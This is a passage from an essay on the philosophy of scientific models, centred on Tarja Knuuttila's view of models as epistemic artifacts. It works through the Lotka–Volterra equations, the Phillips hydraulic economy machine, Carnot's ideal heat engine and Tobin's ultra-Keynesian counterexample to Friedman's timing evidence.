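# Scientific Models as Epistemic Tools: Inference, Manipulation and Degrees of Understanding

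## Scientific models and how false ones can teach

A scientific model is an object, equation, diagram, program or organism that people work with to learn about something else or act on it. Climate researchers run programs that stand in for the atmosphere, naval engineers tow miniature ships, and economists solve equations for markets that have never existed. Philosophers of science have usually said this works because a good model depicts its subject accurately, at least in part. Since the early 2000s Tarja Knuuttila, and later Adrian Currie, have argued for a different starting point. They treat a model as a tool for gaining knowledge (an "epistemic tool"), whose value depends on how people build it and what they can do with it. Both explanations have to cover models that have very little in common.

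### An equation, a water machine and a rat

In the 1920s Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra independently wrote down a pair of equations for predators and their prey. If $x$ is the number of prey and $y$ the number of predators, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ax - bxy, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = cxy - dy.$$

In the Lotka–Volterra model, prey multiply at rate $a$ and die when they meet predators. Predators multiply by eating and otherwise die off at rate $d$. The two populations rise and fall in cycles, with the predators' peaks trailing the prey's. Unlike real animals, the prey never run short of food and the predators never get full, and the equations allow fractions of an animal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* lists the model among "toy models", which simplify and distort so heavily that they usually predict badly.

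The Phillips machine uses flowing water to model a national economy. Bill Phillips, a New Zealand electrical engineer who had turned to economics, and the economist Walter Newlyn built the prototype in a Croydon garage in the summer of 1949, with £100 from Newlyn's department at Leeds. *The Moniac* (Bissell, 2007) describes the later version. Water entered at the top as national income. Some branched off as taxes and some as savings, and the rest ran on as consumption. Other pipes carried imports and exports, and the level in each tank showed a stock of money. Floats and pulleys worked the valves, so the level in one place changed the flow in another, while pens recorded changes in interest rates or exports. The machine ran through an economic cycle of several years in a few minutes. Users could cut tax rates or increase the money supply and watch the effects. According to *Historical Echoes*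 (Farber, 2012), a drastic enough change could splash water onto the floor.

Under the plumbing lay some short algebra. Let $u$ be production, $v$ consumption, $w$ stocks and $p$ the price, all measured from a point at which the system is at rest. Stocks change by the gap between production and consumption, so $dw/dt = u - v$. Phillips assumed that the other quantities vary in proportion to price: $u = lp$, $v = mp$ and $w = np$. If consumption now jumps by an amount $\Delta v$, the price follows the path

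$$p = \frac{\Delta v}{l-m}\left(1 - e^{\frac{l-m}{n}t}\right).$$

If a higher price raises production ($l$ is positive) and lowers consumption and stocks ($m$ and $n$ are negative), the exponential term dies away and the price climbs to $\Delta v/(l-m)$, where production and consumption balance again. Phillips noted that the machine could also handle relationships without a known formula, as long as someone could draw the curve. It was accurate only to within about 4 percent, and Bissell sees its real significance in how it helped people understand the way an economy changes over time. Buyers included Harvard, the Ford Motor Company and the central bank of Guatemala, and Nautilus' *The Rube Goldberg Machine That Mastered Keynesian Economics* puts total sales at about 14.

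A laboratory rat is also a model, although nobody designed it from scratch. Pharmacologists give rats a drug, observe the effects on their blood pressure or livers, and draw conclusions about people. Breeders have made the laboratory strains unusually uniform so that one rat's reaction is a fair guide to another's. It is harder to know whether a rat's reaction is a fair guide to a human's, since a rat's body can reach the same result by a different mechanism, or a different result altogether.

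### The terms of the debate

A model's *target system* is the thing or process that people use the model to learn about, change or build. For the examples above, that could be a fishery, the British economy or human patients. *Surrogate reasoning* means reasoning about one system by studying another in its place. For example, in the predator-prey equations, the average number of prey over a full cycle is $d/c$ and the average number of predators is $a/b$. Steady, moderate fishing that catches both kinds at the same rate lowers $a$, the growth rate of the prey, and raises $d$, the death rate of the predators. So the average number of prey goes up and the average number of predators goes down. Someone who has studied only the equations can therefore form a surprising hypothesis about a real fishery, that fishing can leave more of the prey species in the water.

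In this debate, a model *represents* a real target system when it stands for that system, as a map stands for a city. The full term is "external representation", which distinguishes this relation from the meanings that parts of a model have within it. In a hydraulic economic model, for example, a label on a pipe can mean "savings" even if no country's savings behave as the water does.

An *idealization* is a deliberate simplification or distortion built into a model. Some idealizations, which philosophers call Aristotelian, only leave things out. For example, a mechanical model of the solar system gives the positions of the planets over time but omits their chemistry. Galilean idealization, named after Galileo's way of working, adds something the modeler knows to be false, such as ice without friction or traders who know everything.

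A model's omissions are fairly easy to excuse, since a street map without trees contains no false information about trees. Assumptions known to be false are harder to excuse, because it is unclear why anyone should trust a conclusion about fish, prices or patients that depends on them.

One reply is that the falsehoods are small, or at least that scientists could correct them later. Ronald Laymon made this idea precise by treating the idealized case as a limit. As ice becomes smoother, a puck's motion approaches the frictionless case, so a physicist may apply conclusions about the ideal rink to the real one. This reasoning fails for boiling water, because the standard theory yields a perfectly sharp change of phase only for infinitely many particles, and a kettle contains a finite number. If a physicist corrects that assumption, the theory no longer yields the sharp transition. Robert Batterman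 and Collin Rice have argued more generally that scientists cannot remove some distortions without dismantling the model.

Even when a model copies its target accurately, scientists need to know more before they can use it to draw conclusions about the target. Engineers who test a 1:100 model of a ship cannot find the real ship's water resistance by multiplying the model's by 100, because the two are related in a complicated, nonlinear way that took a great deal of separate study to work out.

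### Sharing a structure

Most philosophers who took up the question agreed that models teach us about the world because they represent it, but they disagreed about what representation is. Knuuttila (2011), in *Modelling and representing*, sorts their answers by whether representation involves only the model and its target or also the people who use the model.

Structural accounts belong to the first family. In mathematics, a structure is a collection of objects and the relations among them, and it doesn't matter what the objects are. Two structures are *isomorphic* when every object in the first can be paired with exactly one object in the second, with none left over, so that a relation holds among objects in one structure exactly when the matching relation holds among their partners. A family tree and a company's chart of who manages whom are isomorphic if they have the same shape, with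 "is a parent of" matched to "manages".

The pendulum and the electric circuit are a standard example in physics of two systems that obey equations of the same form. For small swings, the angle $\theta$ of a pendulum of length $\ell$ obeys $\ddot{\theta} = -(g/\ell)\,\theta$. The charge $q$ in a circuit made of a coil and a capacitor obeys $\ddot{q} = -(1/LC)\,q$. Replacing $\theta$ with $q$ and $g/\ell$ with $1/LC$ therefore turns every result about the pendulum's small swings into a result about the circuit, and the reverse substitution works too.

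The account is appealing because it explains how surrogate reasoning works, why mathematics applies to the world, and what makes a model good. If a model and its target are isomorphic, each part of the model has a counterpart in the target, and we can reason about the target by looking up these counterparts. The model's material hardly matters on this account. *Epistemic artifacts and the modal dimension of modeling* (Knuuttila, 2021) quotes Steven French and James Ladyman, who wrote that "the specific material of the model is irrelevant". On this view, the water in Phillips's pipes is incidental, and people learned from the pattern of flows that the machine shared with an economy.

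Suárez (2003), in *Scientific representation*, raised several objections to the view that models represent by isomorphism, and to the looser view that a model represents whatever it is similar to. Many of these objections go back to Nelson Goodman's criticism of resemblance as a theory of pictures.

Isomorphism is symmetric, so if the machine has the same structure as the economy, the economy has the same structure as the machine. But the British economy did not represent the machine. Every structure is also isomorphic to itself, yet most things do not represent themselves.

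The account also makes misrepresentation impossible. J. J. Thomson pictured the atom as a ball of positive charge with electrons set into it. His model was still a model of the atom, which is why we can say it was wrong. If representing a target means having exactly its structure, then Thomson's model did not represent the atom and so could not be wrong about it. I think this is the most damaging objection, given how many models contain deliberate falsehoods.

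Isomorphism also lacks direction, in that a pattern does not determine what it represents. The pendulum equation fits the circuit equally well. Suárez's *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation* gives the example of a spiral staircase, which can stand for a spring or for DNA, depending on who is using it and why. Mathematicians studied Hilbert spaces before physicists needed them for quantum theory. If shared structure were enough for representation, that mathematics would already have been a theory of quantum mechanics.

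Defenders of the structural view have responded by loosening the mapping. A homomorphism, for example, preserves relations but need not work in both directions, and a partial isomorphism tolerates gaps. These changes help with symmetry and omissions but much less with outright distortions, and they don't settle which target a model represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) notes that hardly anyone explicitly defended the bare version, which critics largely extrapolated from a separate account of the makeup of scientific theories.

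Shared structure could still be a standard of accuracy for models that represent their targets for some other reason. This use also has a problem, because a target such as an economy is not a mathematical structure. Someone has to decide which objects it contains (households, firms or whole sectors) and which relations to record, and different decisions give different structures for the model to match.

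### Adding the users

Pragmatic accounts start from those decisions and hold that a model represents a target only because people use it that way. In Ronald Giere's four-part formula, agents intend to use a model to represent a part of the world for some purpose. They propose that the model resembles the target in certain respects and to a certain degree, and they may be mistaken.

This answers the objections. Users determine the direction of representation, since economists used the machine to think about the economy and nobody did the reverse. Misrepresentation is a proposal that turns out to be false.

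This leaves little to explain how people learn from models. Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen took the idea to its extreme when they wrote that a salt shaker on the dinner table can represent Madagascar if someone stipulates that it does. Perhaps it can, but nobody will learn any geography from it. Suárez therefore adds that a model must also allow competent users to draw specific inferences about the target, but he declines on principle to say what gives it that capacity. He and Francesca Pero state that accounts like his do not require such an explanation. Knuuttila replied in 2011 that, if so, "not much is gained" by saying that models give us knowledge because they represent.

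The two families thus leave a dilemma. A strong notion of representation would explain why scientists can learn from models but excludes many of the models they actually learn from, while a weak notion includes those models but explains very little.

Some pragmatists try to avoid the problem by saying that people make a model represent its target, but that its success still depends on similarity or shared structure. Chakravartty (2010), in *Informational versus functional theories of scientific representation*, goes further and calls the conflict between the two families of theories only apparent. "Informational" theories concern the objective relation between a model and its target, while "functional" theories concern what people do with the model. He also argues that the success of models would be incomprehensible without some similarity to their targets.

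Knuuttila rejects the proposed reconciliation because, for a pragmatist, what a representation is depends on how people use it, so the two questions cannot be separated. Her stronger objection is that scientists can compare a model's results with their data but cannot directly compare the model with, say, the hidden workings of an economy. They have to infer any similarity, tentatively, after the modeling has gone well. Chakravartty may still be right that successful models resemble their targets in some respects, but this would not show which respects those are, or explain how anyone learned of the resemblance from a model full of known falsehoods.

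### Learning by building and using

Morgan and Morrison (1999) had already moved attention away from the match between model and target. In *Models as mediating instruments*, they argued that models are partly independent of both theory and data, which lets scientists use them as instruments for investigating both. A thermometer would be no use for checking a theory of heat if its readings simply followed from the theory. Models, similarly, contain ingredients that come from neither theory nor observation, such as analogies, mathematical techniques and practical compromises. People learn from models both by building them and by using them.

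The Phillips machine illustrates both. As a student, Phillips struggled with whether savings must always equal investment, and he made progress by picturing money as water in a tank. If savings flow in and investment flows out, the two can differ while the water level is changing but must match once it settles. To build the machine, he and Newlyn then had to specify every connection, and some of the answers came from hydraulics. Water leaves a deep tank faster than a shallow one, but not in proportion to its depth. Phillips therefore cut tapered outlet slots, with a width inversely proportional to the square root of the height, to make the outflow proportional to the depth. This shape came from neither economic theory nor statistics, but the model would not have behaved as intended without it.

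People also learned by using the machine. Newlyn found it most valuable for students trying to reconcile several apparently conflicting ideas, and he recommended letting one or two students at a time take part in the experiments. One machine was a mirror image of the others, so that economists could connect two machines representing national economies and watch how they disturbed each other. Bissell reports that this seems to have led to important new insights into international economics.

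None of this proves that the machine was right about any actual economy. A student can learn perfectly how its tanks behave and still be misled about Britain. Morgan and Morrison suggested a better place to look for the source of the learning, in the work people do on a model, but Knuuttila thinks they left the idea "somewhat underdeveloped". She argues that if people learn from models by working on them, a model must have a tangible form they can work on, even when it is only an equation on paper. She went on to develop an account of models as artifacts that people build to answer particular questions.

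## Knuuttila: models as artifacts built to answer questions

Knuuttila's account began with a parser, a computer program that gives each word in a text a grammatical description. In *A Parser as an Epistemic Artifact*, Knuuttila and Voutilainen (2003) used this example to argue that scientists call many things models that philosophers' definitions leave out. Atro Voutilainen, a linguist, had worked on parsers that use a "constraint grammar". Such a parser first lists every reading a word could have, such as the noun and verb readings of "saw". It then applies rules, written by linguists, that remove the readings that don't fit the surrounding words. One rule removes the verb readings of any word directly after "the", which leaves only the noun reading of "saw" in "the saw broke".

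A parser can label words correctly even if human readers do nothing of the kind, so it can be useful without accurately representing a reader's mind. Linguists still learn about English by building one, because running it on a large collection of texts reveals exceptions to rules that looked safe. Building a parser also raises questions that the writer of a grammar book can avoid, such as whether every word in ordinary prose has a single correct label. Voutilainen tested this in 1999 by having trained linguists label the same texts, and they agreed almost completely.

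The 2003 paper concluded that nobody can understand a model apart from what people are trying to do with it. It also held that a model needs a material form that several people can access, and that the model can itself become an object of study.

Boon and Knuuttila (2009), in *Models as Epistemic Tools in Engineering Sciences*, extended the idea to engineers, who use models to create or improve devices and materials. An engineer designing a new turbine may have no turbine to compare the model with. She can still vary the angle of the blades in the model, see what follows, and build the version that works best. Boon and Knuuttila argued that such models are valuable because they are constructed as independent systems that people can reason with. A defender of representation could reply that the model represents the planned turbine, and that engineers do check the finished one against it. But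 they make that check after they have used the model to design the turbine.

Knuuttila accepts that many models represent real systems successfully, and in 2011 she explicitly rejected the view that models don't represent anything. She does not object to the notion of representation itself. She objects to philosophers starting with one model and one target and expecting the relation between them to explain how scientists gain knowledge. Knuuttila calls this pair the "model-target dyad" and argues that it is the wrong unit of analysis. Someone who looks only at the Phillips machine and the British economy will miss the work of deciding how to connect the tanks, the other models that economists had at hand, and the difference it made that Phillips worked with water. In her overview *Artifactual Approach to Modeling* (2024), she still calls the pair "too restrictive a unit of analysis".

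Her claim allows that a model may turn out to represent its target quite well. She regards this as an achievement that scientists need separate evidence for, so they cannot assume it at the outset as their reason for trusting the model.

The 2011 paper lists five features of models that help people learn from them: constrained design, non-transparent means of representation, an orientation toward results, concrete manipulability and distributed justification. An account that considers only the relation between a model and its target leaves out all five.

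### Constrained design

Scientists leave most of the world out of a model so that they can handle one question about it. Knuuttila's later papers therefore call models "erotetic devices", from the Greek word for asking. An erotetic device is an artificial system of dependencies that its makers have limited so that they can answer a particular scientific question.

Knuuttila (2020), in *Models, Fictions and Artifacts*, uses Volterra's predator-prey equations as an example. Drawing on historical work she did with Andrea Loettgers, she explains that Volterra had wanted for decades to bring the methods of physics, especially differential calculus, into biology and economics, and that fish in the Adriatic after the First World War gave him a good case. This corrects the story philosophers often tell, in which he set out to explain what had happened to the fish. Ecologists of his time tended to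 attribute rises and falls in animal populations to changes in the environment. Volterra asked whether two species could produce such swings by themselves, so he imagined a world that contained only the predators, the prey, and their "voracity and fertility". If he had included the weather, a cycle in the model would not have answered his question, because the weather might have caused it.

Volterra needed other assumptions to write differential equations that he could handle. He assumed that the number of fish was a continuous quantity, that all members of a species were identical, and that births and deaths were proportional to the number of animals alive.

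Some philosophers compare idealization to a laboratory experiment. An experimenter seals a chamber to keep out disturbances, and a modeler assumes the disturbances away. Knuuttila thinks the comparison is partly right, but it presupposes that the modeler already knows which causes matter. It also fits badly with assumptions made for the sake of the mathematics, because these set up a situation the equations can describe rather than excluding disturbances. It can be hard to know which of these assumptions is responsible for the result.

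The predator-prey cycles are a case in point. Suppose the prey can run short of food, so that their growth slows as they approach some maximum number $K$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ax\left(1 - \frac{x}{K}\right) - bxy.$$

If $K$ is large enough to support any predators, any swings now die out and the two populations settle at constant numbers. The endless cycles of the original model therefore depend on the seemingly harmless simplification that prey never run short of food. Volterra's equations do answer his question, since they describe one way two species could keep each other cycling. But the simplicity that made the question answerable also hid how fragile the answer was. Knuuttila accepts this, since she holds that idealizations usually help and harm at once, allowing us to investigate some questions while preventing us from investigating others.

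### Carnot's ideal heat engine

The clearest case in physics is the ideal heat engine, which the French engineer Sadi Carnot described in 1824 and which nobody could build. Knuuttila and Boon (2009) studied it in *How do models give us knowledge*. In Carnot's time, steam engines were already pumping water out of mines and driving ships, but engineers improved them largely by trial and error. Nobody knew whether the improvements had a limit, or whether another substance would work better than steam.

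Carnot stripped the engine down to a gas in a cylinder, a piston, a hot body and a cold body. He left out the furnace, the valves, friction, leaks and any concern with speed. In modern terms, the gas goes through four steps:

1. It expands while touching the hot body, which keeps it at temperature $T_h$. It takes in heat $Q_h$ and pushes the piston.
2. It goes on expanding with no heat flowing in or out, and cools to the temperature of the cold body, $T_c$.
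3. The piston compresses it while it touches the cold body, and it gives off heat $Q_c$.
4. The piston compresses it further with no heat flowing in or out, until it is back at $T_h$ and at its original volume.

Suppose the gas expands by a factor $r$ in the first step. For an ideal gas, the heat it takes in is $Q_h = nRT_h \ln r$, where $n$ is the amount of gas and $R$ is a constant. In the third step it shrinks by the same factor and gives off $Q_c = nRT_c \ln r$. The factors match because the second and fourth steps connect the same two temperatures, and an ideal gas with no heat flowing must change its volume by a fixed factor to get from one to the other. The engine's efficiency is the share of the incoming heat that becomes work:

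$$\eta = \frac{Q_h - Q_c}{Q_h} = 1 - \frac{T_c}{T_h}.$$

With a hot body at 600 K and a cold one at 300 K (about 327 °C and 27 °C), the efficiency is 50 percent. Out of every 1,000 joules of heat, 500 become work and 500 end up in the cold body. An engineer can also use the formula to compare improvements. Making the hot body 100 degrees hotter raises the limit to about 57 percent, while making the cold body 100 degrees colder raises it to about 67 percent.

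Carnot extended this result from one imaginary engine to all engines by noticing that his could run backward, using work to move heat from the cold body to the hot one. Suppose a better engine could turn 1,000 joules from the hot body into 600 joules of work and release 400 into the cold body. Then 500 joules of that work could run Carnot's engine in reverse, taking 500 joules from the cold body and returning 1,000 to the hot one. The hot body would have lost no heat overall, the cold body would have lost 100 joules, and 100 joules of work would be left over. The two engines could keep doing this, driving a ship by cooling the sea. Physicists take that to be impossible, so no engine can be better than Carnot's, whatever substance it uses.

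Carnot had to leave out friction to get this result. If he had included it, he would have calculated how much work one particular engine delivers, but he wanted to know the most that any engine could deliver. The omissions also make the engine useless as a machine. Heat flows only between things at different temperatures, so an engine whose gas is exactly as hot as the hot body would take forever to complete a cycle. A more realistic model would have been less useful for finding the limit, although it would have been more help in designing a boiler.

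Carnot also had the nature of heat wrong. He relied on the caloric theory, which held that heat is a substance that cannot be created or destroyed. He thought that heat did work by falling from a hot place to a cold one, like water on a mill wheel, without being used up. He therefore reached his conclusion by a slightly different route, in which a better engine would produce work out of nothing. He also concluded, correctly, that heat yields more work in falling from 50 °C to 0 °C than from 100 °C to 50 °C. The modern formula gives limits of about 15 percent for the lower fall and 13 percent for the upper one.

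Carnot never had that formula. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) rebuilt the theory around the conservation of energy, and Thomson used Carnot's engine to define a scale of absolute temperature. The engine thus helped physicists develop the concepts they now use to describe it. This is hard to explain if a model's value comes from matching a target that scientists have already described.

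Accuracy still mattered, because the limit applies to a real engine only if that engine takes heat from something no hotter than $T_h$ and releases heat to something no colder than $T_c$. An engineer using the formula has to get those two facts right but can ignore nearly everything else about the engine.

### Notations and materials

Knuuttila uses "non-transparency" to mean that equations, pictures and physical materials all affect what people can conclude from a model. Philosophers often write as if scientists could choose a notation or material that has no such effect, or could at least remove the effect.

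Galileo knew that shipbuilders could not judge a large ship's strength from a small one. A large ship hauled out of the water may break under its own weight, although a small one of the same shape and wood is safe. Doubling every length makes the ship eight times as heavy but only quadruples the cross-section of each beam, which determines the beam's strength. The small ship's size therefore affects the answer to whether the ship will break, even though it looks like a mere convenience.

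Notation matters even when two models have exactly the same structure. The cognitive scientist Jiajie Zhang ran experiments in the 1990s with tic-tac-toe and other games that share its structure. In one game of this kind, two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. This is hard to play well until someone arranges the numbers in a square:

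$$\begin{matrix} 2 & 7 & 6 \\ 9 & 5 & 1 \\ 4 & 3 & 8 \end{matrix}$$

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other set of three numbers does. The game is therefore isomorphic to tic-tac-toe. A player with the square can see that her opponent is about to complete a line, while a player with only the numbers has to work this out by adding. Knuuttila takes Zhang's results to indicate that people generally find visual versions of a problem easier than numerical ones. If only the shared structure mattered, the two games would be equally easy.

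Marion Vorms, a philosopher of science, has made the same point about physics, with classical mechanics as one of her examples. Newton's and Lagrange's formulations make the same predictions about any pendulum but suit different questions. Newton's works with forces, so a student who wants to know how a pendulum swings has to include the string's unknown pull and then eliminate it. Lagrange's works with energies, which she can write using only the pendulum's angle, so the pull never appears. If she wants to know whether the string will snap, Newton's formulation gives her the pull directly, as $mg\cos\theta + m\ell\dot{\theta}^2$ for a weight of mass $m$, while in Lagrange's she would have to put it back in as an extra unknown.

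To sort out these effects, Knuuttila distinguishes a model's *representational mode* from its *representational medium*. The mode is the kind of sign the model uses, such as language, equations, pictures or diagrams. The medium is the material that carries the signs, such as ink on paper, a computer or living cells. Natural language is a single mode that people can express in two media, speech and writing.

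A change of mode can let scientists study new questions. Ecologists have rebuilt the predator-prey model as a simulation that follows each animal separately. The simulation is harder to analyze than the two equations, but ecologists can use it to study what happens when particular animals meet in particular places. The equations can't be used for this because they contain no individuals or places.

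The medium matters more for some models than for others. The San Francisco Bay model is a basin of about 1.5 acres in which real water imitates the tides and rivers of the bay. People used it to show that a plan to dam the bay would be disastrous, and nobody built the dams. The model was useful partly because it shared water and salinity with the bay. The medium matters much less for an equation. Knuuttila grants that it usually makes no difference whether a mathematician writes on a chalkboard or a whiteboard, but she insists that it helps to write somewhere, because people use the marks to remember, calculate and prove things.

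It may seem odd that Knuuttila's account refers to "representational" modes and media when it sets representation aside. Sanches de Oliveira criticizes it on these grounds in *Making Artifactualism Leaner and Meaner*, arguing that existing versions of the tool view still treat models as representational tools. He defends a leaner version without that assumption.

In 2021 Knuuttila answered the charge of contradiction by separating internal from external representation. Her example is a road sign that warns of a dangerous turn. The sign has an internal meaning that anyone who knows the system of traffic signs can understand, even when it is lying in a warehouse. Once a road crew puts the sign up in front of an actual bend, it also represents that bend externally.

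She suspects that philosophers have found it obvious that models represent partly because they conflated these two relations. The distinction also allows for models of things that don't exist, such as an economy that James Tobin invented to test an argument about money, or a genetic circuit, the repressilator, that biologists designed from scratch. It means she doesn't contradict herself, but it won't satisfy Sanches de Oliveira, since internal representation is still a kind of representation.

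### Starting from the result

Modelers often start with the behavior they want and look for a system that will produce it. Knuuttila calls this "results-orientedness". She borrows an observation from the philosopher Paul Humphreys that a fairly small number of mathematical forms, which he calls computational templates, recur in many fields. Scientists reuse these templates because they know how to solve them and because different phenomena can show similar patterns.

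The predator-prey equations became such a template. In 1967 the economist Richard Goodwin used equations of the same form for the conflict between workers and employers, with the employment rate replacing the prey and wages' share of income replacing the predators. High employment lets workers win higher wages, which cut into profits and investment. Employment then falls, and wages weaken until hiring picks up again. The Ising model, which physicists devised for magnets, has also spread to other fields.

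This borrowing is puzzling if philosophers look only at one model and its target. Goodwin wanted to explain cycles, and he used a form that was known to produce them rather than deriving his equations from a close, part-by-part description of an economy.

Choosing equations because they produce cycles is also the method's weakness, since the appearance of cycles is then poor evidence that the equations capture the cause. Knuuttila describes a template's early success as a starting point, after which modelers usually adjust the template to suit its new subject. She adds that a model should yield results that nobody built into it, preferably unexpected ones. Volterra's equations met that condition by implying that fishing can increase the number of prey.

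### Working on paper

Knuuttila's evidence that people need something concrete to work on comes from chemistry. In the 1810s the Swedish chemist Jöns Jacob Berzelius introduced formulas in which letters stand for elements and numbers for their proportions. The historian Ursula Klein calls these formulas "paper tools", because chemists used them to work out what substances might be made of. In the late 1820s, for instance, the French chemists Jean-Baptiste Dumas and Polydore Boullay proposed that alcohol and ether are both compounds of ethylene gas with water. In modern formulas, their idea was that

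$$\mathrm{C_2H_6O = C_2H_4 + H_2O}, \qquad \mathrm{C_4H_{10}O = 2\,C_2H_4 + H_2O}.$$

Justus Liebig, a German chemist, soon regrouped the letters around a different unit, $\mathrm{C_2H_5}$, so that ether became two of these units and an oxygen atom. A chemist could try out either grouping in a minute with a pen. Klein wrote that the reshuffling worked "without any syntactic restriction besides additivity", meaning that the letters only had to add up. Regrouping would have been much harder with the full names of the substances, or with long sentences about their proportions. But the notation also allowed groupings that no real substance has, so chemists still needed laboratory work to choose between the possible groupings.

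Knuuttila concludes from such cases that it is easier to understand how people learn from models if models are things that people can handle. If models were purely abstract structures, she argues, it would be hard to see how anyone could learn from them unless they matched their targets.

The obvious objection is that a single model can appear in many notations and places. Lotka and Volterra wrote their equations independently, textbooks use different letters, and wiping the equations off a board does not destroy the predator-prey model. This suggests that the model is abstract and that the equations on the board merely describe it.

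Knuuttila replies first that different notations can lead people to different conclusions, as with the pendulum, so an abstract structure cannot by itself explain what they learn. Her second reply is that many philosophers treat physical and mathematical models inconsistently. They say that the San Francisco Bay model is the basin of water and that the technical drawings only describe it, but that a mathematical model is something other than the written equations, which only describe it. Knuuttila thinks the equations correspond to the basin, since they are what people work on, and the drawings correspond to the commentary in which a modeler explains her assumptions. She also rejects the idea that the model is an imaginary object in scientists' minds, because they could not inspect it together.

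Her replies work better for some changes of notation than for others. Replacing $x$ with $N$ doesn't change what anyone can infer, and she has conceded that the choice of board doesn't either. In these cases it is natural to speak of one model with several copies, as people speak of one novel. People can also work through a very simple model in their heads. The examples give good support to the claim that people usually need some concrete form to learn from a model and share it, but much less to the stronger claim that the model *is* that concrete thing.

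Knuuttila holds that every model has both an abstract and a concrete side. El Skaf and Stuart (2025), in *Scientific Models and TEs*, contrast her position with a more radical version of the tool view, on which all models are material. They also object that calling models tools only postpones the question of what models are. The objection seems right, though the question may matter less to someone who wants to know how people learn from models.

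Defenders of representation can also accept that notation matters. Sartori (2026), in *Representation and Artefactualism*, replies to Knuuttila by defending a theory that defines a model as an object together with an interpretation. For the Phillips machine, the object is the machine. For the predator-prey model, he allows it to be a fictional object or a mathematical structure, which scientists pick out with words, pictures or equations. Different notations can therefore pick out the same object. But the theory doesn't explain why Newton's equations are better than Lagrange's for finding out whether a string will snap, unless Sartori also counts the choice of notation as part of the model.

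### Where the justification comes from

A model that is easy to work with can still mislead people, so Knuuttila also has to explain when they should trust what they learn from it. On the usual view, they should trust it if the model resembles its target in the relevant ways. Knuuttila points out that scientists can only infer this resemblance, and that they often adjust the model and the data to fit each other. A good fit is then the result of a lot of work, so it cannot be the basis for trusting what the model teaches.

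Knuuttila thinks a model's justification comes from the whole modeling process, starting with the ingredients. Marcel Boumans, a historian of economics, studied how economists built models of the business cycle and compared the work to baking a cake without a recipe. They combined theoretical ideas, mathematical techniques, analogies and data until these fit together. Some of the ingredients were already supported, and part of that support carries over to the finished model. Carnot likewise built his engine from measured properties of gases and the well-founded belief that perpetual motion is impossible, but also from the caloric theory, which was well established at the time and false.

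The rest of the justification comes from what Knuuttila calls triangulation, which means comparing a model with other models, with experiments and with background theory. Carnot's limit survived the loss of the caloric theory in this way, because Clausius and Thomson could derive it again from different principles. Michael Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman similarly tested whether the fishing result depends on treating a population as a continuous quantity, by building simulations in which individual predators hunt individual prey. Killing both kinds of animal at the same rate still shifted the balance toward the prey, so the result does not come from the calculus alone.

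None of this involves comparing a single model with a single target, which is why Knuuttila thinks justification can't be explained by looking only at such a pair. But models that share a false assumption can agree on a false result, and adding more models with the same assumption will not reveal the mistake. Experiments and observations may reveal it, where they are possible. In 2021 Knuuttila described the whole process as complex, indirect and "usually inconclusive".

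## Two models that depict no actual system

Comparing a model with its target is hard when the target is the Adriatic Sea, and impossible when there is no target. Knuuttila bases much of her 2021 argument on two models without targets, James Tobin's invented economy and a genetic circuit, the repressilator. Scientists learned from both, although neither was originally built to represent a real system.

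### An economy where money turns first and causes nothing

In the 1950s and 1960s, Milton Friedman and his fellow monetarists argued that changes in the quantity of money drive changes in national income and prices. Their Keynesian opponents attributed these changes mainly to investment and government spending. Much of Friedman's evidence concerned timing. He and Anna Schwartz studied American records going back to 1867 and found that the stock of money and its growth rate tended to turn up or down before income did.

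Part of such a lead can come from arithmetic. Anything that rises and falls in a smooth cycle grows fastest a quarter of a cycle before its peak. If money and income moved in perfect step over a four-year cycle, the growth rate of money would still peak a year before income. *Post Hoc Ergo Propter Hoc* (Hammond 2009) describes Tobin's 1970 exchange with Friedman as in some respects a replay of a dispute from around 1960, when the economists Culbertson and Clark challenged Friedman's timing evidence. The Latin phrase, also Tobin's title, means "after this, therefore because of this".

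Tobin took a new approach by accepting Friedman's findings and asking whether an economy in which money has no causal effect could produce them. In his "ultra-Keynesian" model, investment and government spending determine income, and banks supply as much money as people want to hold. Prices are fixed and investment does not respond to interest rates, so money cannot affect income.

Passive money ought to move with income or trail behind it, since people need more money for purchases when incomes are high. Cagan (1989), in *Money-Income Causality*, explains why it leads income in Tobin's model. People in the model also hold money as part of their financial wealth. In a boom, tax revenue rises, so the government borrows less and issues fewer bonds. Tobin assumed that this drop outweighs the extra bonds that companies issue to pay for investment. Financial wealth therefore falls below its trend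 during a boom, which reduces the demand for money.

A version much simpler than Tobin's own is enough to produce the effect. Let $y$, $w$ and $m$ be income, financial wealth and money, each measured from its trend, and let income follow the cycle $y = A\sin\omega t$. Suppose that

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -s\,y, \qquad m = k\,y + h\,w,$$

where $s$ is how strongly a boom holds back the growth of wealth, and $k$ and $h$ are how much money people hold for each dollar of income and of wealth. Solving the first equation gives $w = (sA/\omega)\cos\omega t$, and so

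$$m = A\left(k\sin\omega t + \frac{hs}{\omega}\cos\omega t\right).$$

The cosine peaks a quarter of a cycle before the sine, because wealth starts to fall behind as soon as income rises above its trend, long before income peaks. Money is a mixture of the two, so it peaks between them. If both parts are equally large and the cycle lasts four years, money peaks six months before income, and its growth rate peaks 18 months before. An observer who saw only the dates would probably conclude that money was driving the economy.

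Tobin also built a "Friedman" economy, in which the authorities set the money supply and money does drive income. In one version, people's demand for money depends only on their permanent income, the income they expect over the long run. If they revise that expectation by a tenth of any change in current income, current income has to rise by $10 billion to raise permanent income by $1 billion. An increase in the money supply must then raise current income a great deal, and at once, before people are willing to hold the extra money. As a result, money leads income only briefly. At a 1969 panel in Nantucket, Tobin reported that the ultra-Keynesian economy matched Friedman and Schwartz's summary of leads and lags precisely, while the Friedman economy diverged from it considerably.

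### What the timing could settle

Tobin's model proves that Friedman's timing evidence alone cannot establish that money drives income. According to Tobin, Friedman responded that he knew better than to infer causes from timing. Tobin answered that the many pages on timing were then "descriptive but irrelevant detail". Friedman also complained that the model's money-demand equation was not genuinely Keynesian. He may have been right, but Tobin didn't need to be faithful to Keynes to produce a counterexample.

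The model does not show that money was passive in the United States, and Tobin warned against taking it as a description of any real economy. Cagan, writing in a volume in Schwartz's honor, called its assumptions fragile. For most of American history the government's deficit was small, so it could not have produced large swings in wealth. In the simplified equations, $s$ would then be near zero, or negative if company bonds dominated, and money would move with income or behind it. Cagan also thought the Friedman economy made a poor showing simply because the demand for money depends on more than permanent income.

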